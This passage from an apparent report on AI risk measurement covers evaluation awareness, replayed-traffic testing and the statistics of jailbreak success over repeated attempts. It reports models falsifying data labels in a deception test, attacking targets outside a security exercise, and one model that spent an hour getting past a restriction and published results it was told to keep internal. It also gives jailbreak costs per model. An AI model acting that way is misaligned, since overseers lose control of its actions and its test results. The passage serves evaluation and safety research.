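The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures. The classifier mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. It gave equally high rates for tests of ordinary ability, so a high rate in the first row doesn't show that a model would behave differently. There is some evidence of an effect in the alignment tests, where the monitors judged more often than in replayed conversations that awareness had influenced the model's decisions. The monitors made that judgement by reading the model's reasoning, not from an experiment that removed the cues.

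Results for a newer model show how evaluation awareness makes a good score hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task where they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

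Evaluation awareness can also make a test overstate risk. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the risk in deployment. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by raising every measured failure rate.

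### Agents, new failures and rare ones

Replay is harder when the model acts through tools, because the next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge compared the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

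A simulation can give wrong failure rates even when a judge can't tell it from real use. However, when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own coding tasks with GPT-5.4, they got misalignment rates close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

OpenAI later replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 tasks with Astra and 73 with Sol. The judge picked the simulated version of Astra's tasks as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. So replaying real tasks doesn't always remove evaluation awareness. Excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation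 awareness gave a similar result, with about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra, but this check would miss awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use, not as a measure of safety for outside customers.

Replay can reveal failures that nobody was looking for, if they are common enough. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have detected it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of logged conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues concluded that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is the detection of one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew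 about when they ran the test.

OpenAI says the method can't forecast failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, much as Uesato and colleagues did in simulators. Oversampling wouldn't reveal failures that involve a new model's abilities if the old conversations never called on them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind from that year. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, then paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour getting past a restriction and then published results it had been instructed to post only internally.

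These failures developed over long sequences of actions, each of which could look acceptable on its own. A test built for short tasks doesn't contain such sequences, so no way of combining its results could have revealed the failures. Replaying a single reply in an old conversation would have the same problem if the earlier model had never worked on anything for that long.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. Like the difficult prompts, these tests are drawn from failures that have already happened. The blogger thezvi compared patching one such problem after another to sitting on a time bomb. Before restoring access, OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the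 ones they missed to be low severity. The replay covered only situations that had already gone wrong, so it didn't test how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

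## Attack success as the number of attempts grows

Replaying ordinary traffic produces a failure rate per reply, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal, so the single-attempt success rate understates the risk from anyone who persists. Assuming unlimited attempts overstates the risk. Random sampling gives almost any response some small probability, so an attacker who never stopped would eventually succeed on nearly every request. Every model would then score close to 100%, and the measure would not distinguish between them.

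ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, describes an attacker who makes at most k attempts per request. It equals the single-attempt rate at k = 1 and never falls as k grows, because another attempt can't undo an earlier success. How fast it rises depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests.

### Two models with the same single-attempt rate

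Suppose one attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average against each of two models. Against the "uneven" model, a few requests succeed almost every time and most almost never do. Against the "even" model, most requests have a modest chance of success. The table gives ASR@k for each model, using a formula explained below.

| Attempts per request | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
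| 10 | 37% | 71% |
| 49 | 46% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 99.6% |

Putting the average of 20% into the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts against either model. That figure is right for an attacker who sends ten different requests, picked at random, and needs only one to work. It is far too high for an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request, because repeating a request that almost never works achieves little.

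An attacker who knows which request is most likely to work can do even better. In the earlier invented example of forecasting rare failures, the riskiest of 100,000 queries had a 13% elicitation probability. Twenty tries at that query would give the attacker about a 94% chance of at least one success. Worst-query risk therefore matters much more when people can repeat a query than when each query gets one response.

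The same difference can arise within one real model, as it did when Chouldechova and colleagues made sampling more random.

### Deriving the curve

Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that attack success grows in a regular way with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from a simple model and use it to forecast long attacks from short tests. They call the method SABER. The derivation has four steps:

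1. Each request has a fixed chance θ that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N.
2. The chances vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β).
3. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over that distribution. With Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, the average is

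 1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

4. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so the share still unbroken falls in proportion to N^(−α).

The chance that a single request stays unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the unbroken share of the whole set falls much more slowly. After N attempts, almost all requests with a per-attempt chance of breaking well above 1/N have broken, and those that remain mostly have a chance below about 1/N. If these chances follow a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below 1/N is roughly proportional to (1/N)^α. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so extra attempts help little.

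The same mathematics appeared earlier in work on models that get many tries at a benchmark problem, including *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). An attacker uses repeated tries to get past more refusals rather than to solve more problems.

To forecast a long attack, a tester makes n attempts at each request and estimates α from the results. Dividing the unbroken share at N by the unbroken share at n cancels the first bracket and β with it, which leaves the anchored formula:

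ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α). That factor is 0.79 when α is 0.1, 0.50 when it is 0.3 and 0.10 when it is 1. (One passage in the paper links a small α to fast growth, which contradicts this formula.)

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older method of estimating α, which calculates each problem's observed success rate, sorts the rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. The observed rates are unreliable when there are few attempts. A request that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, and would then look the same as a request that never succeeds. Feng and colleagues instead account for chance variation in each count by finding the α and β that make the success counts of all the requests, taken together,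 most likely.

### Rankings that change with the attack budget

Because curves rise at different speeds, a ranking at one budget can reverse at another. Suppose that 100 attempts per request give model A an ASR of 35% and model B an ASR of 40%, and that α is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. At 1,000 attempts, the anchored formula gives

- A: 1 − 0.65 × 0.1^0.3 = 67%
- B: 1 − 0.60 × 0.1^0.1 = 52%

The curves cross at about 150 attempts, so A is safer against attackers who stop at 100 and B is safer against those who make 1,000. By the same formula, breaking 90% of requests would take about 51,000 attempts for A and 6 billion for B. Those figures extend the formula far beyond what anyone has tested, but they show how much α matters compared with a five-point difference at the start.

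Feng and colleagues tested two automated attack methods, here called P and Q, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. P had the higher success rate with one attempt, but Q had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The next table gives the curves implied by their fitted α and β, and also includes Q's results on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the success rate they measured.

| Method and model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Measured at 1,000 |
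|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P on GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Q on GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 50% | 77% | 90% | 93% |
| Q on Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 35% | 82% | 97% | 98% |

The fitted curves for P and Q cross at about ten attempts, slightly earlier than the observed curves, and the two methods perform almost equally there.

In the last two rows, Llama 3.1 8B looks about three times as safe as GPT-4.1-mini against a single attempt with Q, but it is more vulnerable after 100 attempts. This reversal depends on the judge. With a second judge, attack success was 88.0% and 88.6% for the two models after 1,000 attempts, so Llama lost its early advantage but was not clearly more vulnerable.

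### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on these two models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used two judges, which gave 12 combinations of method, model and judge. For each combination they ran 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them a reliable value for ASR@1000. They then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, picked at random to simulate a short test.

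The mean error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, so its predictions were often much too low and never too high.

The paper's introduction also gives a mean error of 1.25 points for the same setting, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66, so 1.66 is the better figure. A later passage on how the error varies with test length gives 1.8 points for SABER and 9.4 for the simpler forecast, again for 100 and 1,000 attempts. The simpler forecast's error is therefore roughly five to seven times SABER's.

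Forecasts of ASR@1000 were more accurate when they used more attempts per request. The mean error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts and 1.3 points with 200. Very few attempts could also be enough to forecast ASR at a smaller number of attempts. For one combination, a forecast from ten attempts per request was within 0.25 points of the actual ASR@50, while the simpler forecast was off by 22.7 points.

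Feng and colleagues also let the number of attempts vary between requests, as it would in logs of real use. Using an average of 50 attempts per request, they forecast ASR@200 for GPT-4.1-mini to within six points in all six cases, while the simpler forecasts were 8 to 20 points too low.

The mean error is small partly because some cases were easy to forecast. In three of the 12 combinations, attacks had succeeded on more than 99% of requests by 1,000 attempts, so a forecast near 100% could not be far off. The errors look larger relative to the share of requests that survive. In the worst case, 17.5% of requests were forecast to remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but only 11.4% did. A developer relying on that forecast would have overestimated the model's resistance by about half. Nine of the 12 forecasts underestimated attack success, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method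 underestimates it more often than it overestimates it.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many it would take to break 95% of requests. For three combinations, the estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These numbers are close to the 200 attempts already made, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the method is for attacks a hundred times longer.

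### Requests that may never break

The forecasts depend on the set of requests staying the same and on the Beta distribution describing it well. Feng and colleagues statistically tested the Beta assumption, and nine of the 12 combinations passed. One of the other three was borderline and had the largest forecast error. The two clear failures had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so the formula can work reasonably well even when the distribution is somewhat wrong. A pass is also weak evidence of a good fit, because 159 requests are too few to reveal small departures from the Beta distribution.

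A more serious problem is that a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, however small. The model therefore implies that every request eventually breaks. Some requests might never break, for example because a separate filter always blocks the answer. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case, in which π is the share of unbreakable requests and C is the bracket that doesn't depend on N:

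ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

If 20% of the requests to model A above were unbreakable, its curve could never rise above 80%, but the anchored formula would forecast 96% at a million attempts. A short test can't show which is right, because a tester would expect 100 failures in a row from both an unbreakable request and one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts. The paper's main forecasts don't use the extended formula, and none goes beyond 1,000 attempts.

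The fitted α also depends on the requests in the test. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model on only 80 of the 159 requests, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. The method therefore tolerates a smaller sample from the same collection, but the researchers warn that all their extrapolations may change if the distribution of requests shifts.

If the collection of requests is large enough, testers do best to spread their attempts over many of them. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Testers can therefore use mostly short attacks even when the test is meant for long ones.

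### Attempts that depend on each other

The SABER model, like the best-of-k formula, assumes independent attempts, but many attackers use each refusal to improve the next attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the arrangement of attempts matters as well as their number. They compared two attack methods on one small open model. One sends the same prompt each time, so its attempts are independent. The other revises its prompt after each refusal and normally runs five separate searches of up to five rounds each.

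| Setting | Repeated prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one response; five searches of up to five rounds | 32% | 64% |
| Changed: five responses; one search of up to five rounds | 66% | 16% |

The method with independent attempts improved roughly as a model would predict if the chance of success varied between requests. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have broken about 85% of them, but the actual figure was 66%. The number of responses is one possible reason the revising method lost most of its success. Another is that it also lost four of its five starting points, and a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate these effects, and they didn't repeat it to measure how much the rates vary by chance.

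A single count of attempts therefore describes an adaptive attack poorly. Two attacks that collect the same number of responses can also take different amounts of effort, because a method that revises its prompts uses extra computation to rewrite them and assess the replies.

### Lucky verdicts

In the SABER model, θ is the probability that the judge counts an attempt as a success, whether or not the response is harmful. False positives add up over many attempts, so an accurate forecast of the attack success curve can partly be a forecast of the judge's mistakes.

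Feng and colleagues used a specialized classifier and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, and the choice of judge changed the curve. For method Q on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% and α was 0.81 with the classifier, compared with 88.0% and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini judged its own answers when it was also the model under attack.

The gap between judges can be even wider after many attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 100 times, ASR@100 was 50% with the strictest judge, 80% with the trained classifier and 100% with the judge that looks for refusal phrases. One of the researchers also read the responses and estimated roughly 42%, but describes this estimate as informal and subjective.

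A search that stops at the first flagged response tends to pick out the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge decides partly at random and flags a certain kind of borderline response 5% of the time. It will almost certainly flag at least one of 100 such responses, and the attack will be recorded as a success, even though the judge would flag that same response again only 5% of the time.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, measured how often such successes hold up under repeated evaluation. They ran four attack methods against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their stricter score counts an attack as successful only if every one of several evaluations gives a verdict of "harmful". Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of method, model and judge. For one method, the rate fell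 from 96% to 80%. Lucky draws therefore inflated the success rates but did not change the ranking of the methods.

Almost all of this inflation came from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, one evaluation and ten gave identical success rates. When they raised the temperature to 1, the rates fell by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, at ten evaluations. A temperature of zero doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

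Stricter selection during the attack also raised the success rate under ten later evaluations. The rate rose by 12 to 30 points when the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, because the search no longer stopped at borderline responses.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper describes a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With five runs of each prompt, a set of ten would give only 50 results per combination, and the rates quoted in the text are all even percentages, which fits that number. The researchers tested only small and medium-sized open models, leaving out commercial systems partly because testing them would probably have broken the providers' terms of service.

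Consistency of success can also refer to the model under attack. Monteuuis and colleagues contrast ASR@k, for which one success in k attempts is enough, with the share of requests for which all k attempts succeed. If a request has a chance θ, the probability that all k attempts succeed is θ^k. For the two invented models with a single-attempt rate of 20%, the results after ten attempts are:

| Rule | Uneven model | Even model |
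|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | 37% | 71% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 7.5% | 0.1% |

The two rules rank the models in opposite orders. The first suits an attacker who needs one good answer and can recognize it, while the second suits someone who wants a prompt that works every time, for instance to build into a product or share with people less willing to retry.

### What the forecast is a forecast of

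SABER predicts the result of a longer run of the same program, on the same requests, with the same judge, but not what a person would achieve. Results also differ greatly between programs. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same classifier as judge, the three attack methods had α values of 0.16, 0.37 and 0.99, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 75%, 93% and almost 100% of the requests. So α depends on the attack as much as on the model, and the value for one method does not predict the value for another.

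A person may change methods after a few refusals, learn from other people's successes or lose interest, and each of these breaks the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Feng and colleagues compared their forecasts only with longer runs of the programs they had already sampled.

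## Whether limited budgets describe human attackers

People differ in several ways from the attacker that ASR@k describes, who makes up to k tries at every request and then stops:

- They learn between attempts, so a wording that works on one request gets a trial on the next.
- They hold long conversations, so one "attempt" can be a single message or an hour of talk.
- They choose their targets and can leave a system that resists for one that doesn't.
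- They share successes, which pools their tries.
- They give up, some after one refusal and others after weeks.

A budgeted score can be far too low when attackers learn from their successes. Suppose each try at a harmful request succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000. A program that makes 25 tries at each of 50 requests has an ASR@25 of 2.5%, so about one of its 1,250 tries should succeed. If a person can reuse whatever works on the first request, they need about 1,000 tries on average to find it and then 49 more for the other requests. That is fewer tries than the program made, and it yields 50 successes. ASR@k doesn't reflect this because it gives every request its own budget of k tries, while the person makes nearly all their tries on the first request.

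Giving up has the opposite effect. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time, nine in ten people quit after five tries, and the rest make 1,000. The average is about 105 tries. If everyone made that many, 65% would succeed, but only 14% do, because the persistent few would almost all have succeeded with far fewer than 1,000 tries. Each extra try adds less than the one before, so for a given average, variation in persistence always lowers the share who succeed.

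### What attackers of deployed classifiers did

The best evidence on real attackers comes from work on classifiers rather than language models. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) combines the experience of researchers with that of staff at Facebook and security companies. Strong attack programs use gradients to work out which small change to an input will do the most damage.

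They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a victim may never find out why a classifier failed.

A security company then gave them a month of logs from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The other 4,500 reflected ordinary distribution shift. They were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

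The 100 suspicious pages relied on easy changes to a page's appearance, several of which phishers have used for decades. The pages showed no sign of an attack program, although Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from a finished page how its author made it. They concluded that attackers have little reason to use a harder method when an easy one works.

A bigger gap in this evidence is that the researchers saw only pages on which the detector was unsure. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have gone to the analysts. The sample is therefore good evidence about partly successful attacks but provides little evidence about the best ones.

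The claim has persisted, at least in security research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still relies on the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such a system to test whether an attack would work.

Facebook's system for blocking spam shows why the number of tries is a poor unit of effort. A prohibited post has to get past four layers of defence:

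1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, and this is where the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack do most of their work.

The first layer is partly meant to stop rapid, repeated queries. A blocked attacker usually doesn't know which layer blocked the post, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The best-of-k formula assumes that failed tries have no consequences and that the attacker recognizes success, and neither assumption holds here. If a platform banned an account after three flagged posts, 100 tries would take 34 accounts, and the price of accounts would matter more than the price of tries.

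Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in an exchange reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognizable trace, not finding an input that fools the model. *SpacePhish* (2022) also describes attackers as weighing costs against benefits, and calls worst-case scenarios "an exception".

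### A contest in which queries and time disagreed

A public contest in 2021 gave a rare chance to measure human effort. The organizers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to alter the pages, without changing how they looked, until all seven detectors classified them as harmless. Contestants saw each detector's probability score, and the organizers broke ties by the number of queries.

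Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The experts on the winning team needed about five queries per successful evasion, roughly a thirtieth of the 143 used by the fourth-place team, which probably relied on an automated search.

The teams rank differently by time. The third-placed team was one person, who finished on day 12. The winners were two people who finished on day 42, the last day of the contest. That is 84 person-days against 12, or seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues give eight). The fourth-placed team used the most queries but probably the least human labour.

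The figure of 84 person-days overstates the winners' work, because they said they had waited to see how others did. They had also planned to use a method that needs many queries, but dropped it when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred. They limited their queries because the contest penalized making more. A real attacker will instead try to limit other things, such as time, the number of accounts used and the risk of arrest.

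The contest figures also include only the time spent by people who succeeded, not by those who gave up. They therefore can't show what share of skilled people would succeed within a given number of hours, which is what a budgeted score is meant to forecast.

Researchers seldom measure this effort. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported on the 88 papers about attacks on machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of them counted human work. Papers on attacks mostly counted queries.

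### People and programs against language models

Researchers at Scale AI reported in 2024 that people allowed long conversations with a model often broke defences that had withstood automated attacks. Automated attacks have since improved. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable language models, used as attackers, did about as well as experienced human red-teamers.

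People and programs can succeed equally often at attacking a model but find different failures. According to Panfilov and colleagues, programs with access to a model's internals find strange-looking inputs that people often miss. People have also devised strategies that automated searches did not produce by themselves and that later worked on many models. A developer who tests with only people or only programs would therefore miss some failures, and a combined list would be longer than either success rate suggests.

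Another difference is whether the attacker can recognize a good answer. Panfilov and colleagues ran an automated attack, changing only the model that scored the target's answers during the attack. With a more capable scoring model, the attempt it ranked best succeeded on a larger share of requests, but the share on which at least one of 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed. An attacker with a weak judge therefore gets a good answer among the 25 about as often as one with a strong judge, but often can't pick it out.

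Someone who wants dangerous information because they lack it, and who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, gets less from 25 attempts than ASR@25 suggests. Their success rate may be closer to the single-pick rate. ASR@25 is about right for experts, who get the full benefit of every try.

An automated test can also understate what a skilled person achieves. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that for some of these models, an expert attacker who learns from what works could find about ten times as many general jailbreaks as the automated search did.

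### Hours to a general jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It is the reusable method in the example of the person who learns, so the effort needed to find one is the one-time effort that ASR@k leaves out.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested, so a measure of only whether one exists would rank all of these systems equal. The time needed to find one varied, however. For requests about biological misuse, it took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

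This is the clearest example of a limited-budget measure giving information that a worst-case measure can't. An attacker who stops after an hour would break the first model but probably not the second.

The two times don't measure the same work, though. The 10 minutes include looking up and applying a weakness that was already public, but not discovering it. For the second model, the expert had to develop a new attack. Once someone publishes that attack, the next person might also need only 10 minutes, so the measured time can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

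Each time also comes from a single effort, and the time until a first success varies greatly by luck. If successes arrived at a constant rate, the times for two equally well-defended models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because the second model required a new attack, but without repeated tests, a two- or threefold difference between models would be very weak evidence that one is better defended.

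No single number of hours is right even for one model, because the time needed to break it depends on the request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An average over many topics would hide this gap. Some companies use extra monitoring for biology only, which would explain it. Davies also reports that models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

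The institute's experts are more skilled than most attackers, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the second one. It also warns that a model's compliance may not lead to harm, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The hours experts need are therefore closer to a lower limit on the effort that real misuse takes, unless someone publishes the method.

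### The price in dollars

FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
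| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are limits, like the failure rate estimated from a test with no failures. They apply only to this toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so a model that resists one attack program may still fail against another.

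The judge may also have made the strong models look stronger than they are. Compared with human labels, the leaderboard's judges missed about a third of the successful attacks in biology. If the misses were spread evenly and FAR.AI did not correct for them, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% needed to count. The gap FAR.AI found between models is more than a hundredfold, which is probably too large for this error to explain, but a result of "none found" is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

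Dollars are a better unit than tries for comparing programs, because they put an attack that makes many cheap tries and one that makes a few expensive ones on the same scale. But they still don't describe the human attacker. FAR.AI says that its prices measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it on a market. Some of the attack parts that worked came from public forums and took about 15 minutes to find. The ten-minute jailbreak also depended on this kind of sharing.

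FAR.AI's figures also give reason to doubt that the attackers Apruzzese and colleagues described will keep using only simple methods. Those attackers avoided attack programs because simple tricks worked and programs took skill to build. When an automated search costs less than a pair of shoes, someone with no expertise may choose it. The 2022 evidence covers classifiers and the tools of that time, so it may not describe people who attack language models now.

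An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the lowest price on the list matters more to society than the average. If all four models could give the same harmful help, raising the price of the best-defended one from $14,000 to $100,000 would make no difference to an attacker who can get that help elsewhere for $58. Better safeguards on the most capable model do help if the other models are too weak to be useful to attackers.

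### When the target outgrows the attacker

Whether human effort remains a useful yardstick may depend on how capable the target model is. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by having language models attack each other, in more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse the task. The targets included closed models such as OpenAI's o3.

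Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human strategies, one of which runs over several turns. It attempted the first 50 harmful requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 tries at each. For every attacker-target pair, Panfilov and colleagues kept the highest attack success rate within 25 tries (ASR@25) that any of the methods achieved.

The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. More capable targets were harder to break, and the success rate fell quickly once a target scored higher than the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%. Success correlated more strongly with attackers' scores in subjects like psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics, which may mean that persuasion helps, although the study can't establish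 the cause.

Their forecasting formula uses the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), for both the exam scores and the success rate:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR@25) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

These constants describe the median target. When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the forecast is 31%. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. The table gives the formula's forecasts for that attacker against targets of increasing ability.

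| Target's exam score | Forecast ASR@25 for the human |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this is right, tests by people will become harder to interpret. A low success rate could mean that the model is safe or that the testers are no longer capable enough to break it. In the second case, the test would underestimate the risk from attackers who use a strong AI model as their tool. Panfilov and colleagues expect developers to depend more on automated tests.

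No person took part in the study, however. The forecast for a human attacker comes from putting an exam score into a formula fitted to language models, and a person may be a better or worse attacker than a model with the same score. The human score of 89.8% is also well above the range in the data, where the best model attacker scored 62%. Panfilov and colleagues say the main difference is that people keep learning and use what they discover on one request when they try the next. The formula assumes 25 tries at each request, whereas the institute's expert spent seven hours looking for one method that would work on all of them.

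Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores implied, probably because their safety training was unusually strict. Capability is therefore not the only thing that protects a model. Panfilov and colleagues left these four out when they fitted the curve for target models, and exam scores explained 83% of the variation among the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the success rate of human attacks in a public competition on AI agent security. GPQA scores explained only 9.7% of the variation in attack success rates. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

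The two results, 83% and 9.7%, may conflict less than they appear to. Panfilov and colleagues included very small models, so their targets cover a wide range of ability, which makes any real trend easier to see. The institute's figures cover advanced models, which probably differ less in ability. The tasks also differ, since the competition tested agents and HarmBench tests for harmful answers.

The institute's data are more relevant, though, for forecasting what people will do to a new model, because they come from people. The FAR.AI results point the same way. A toolkit that mostly recombines existing methods broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, and both models are newer than any target in the study by Panfilov and colleagues. An attacker doesn't need to be cleverer than the model if someone else has already found an attack that works.

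### Checking the scores against misuse after release

None of the studies covered so far compares scores measured at a fixed attack budget, such as ASR@100 or a set number of expert hours or dollars, with the misuse a company saw after release. Williams and colleagues came closest by comparing test scores with ChatGPT logs, but those scores were averages with no count of attack attempts.

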